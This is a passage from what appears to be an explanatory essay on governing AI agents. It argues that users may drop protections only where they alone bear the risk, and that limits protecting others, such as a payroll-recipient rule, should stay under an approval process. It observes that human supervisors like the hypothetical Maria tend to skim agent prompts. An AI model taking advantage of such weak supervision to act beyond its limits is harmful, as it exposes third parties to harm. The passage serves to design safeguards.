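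The Frontier Model Forum observes that some users are more skilled and more willing to take risks, and so are better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. That is a good reason to let users choose their protections when they would bear the loss themselves. A programmer who lets an agent rearrange her own project, for example, can reasonably decide to work without most protections. The argument doesn't work well when the agent holds other people's medical records, because the user's tolerance for risk doesn't reduce the harm to the patients.

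Supervisors may also take less care than others would want. Suppose Maria needs 50 minutes a day to read every prompt properly, while a leak might happen once in several years and mostly harm her colleagues. Even if she is conscientious, she has a strong incentive to skim.

Outsiders usually can't tell how closely anyone is supervising an agent. A shop that receives an order from an agent, or a person who receives an unwanted email from one, doesn't know whether anyone checked it first. If the harm to them is the same either way, they have little reason to accept weaker protection because a person was supposed to be supervising the agent.

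Maria's employer could therefore let her relax the limits on actions that affect only her own work, such as rearranging her files or blocking out time in her calendar. Limits that protect other people, including the rule about who may receive the payroll, should stay on while she supervises. If she needs an exception, someone responsible for the payroll should approve it.
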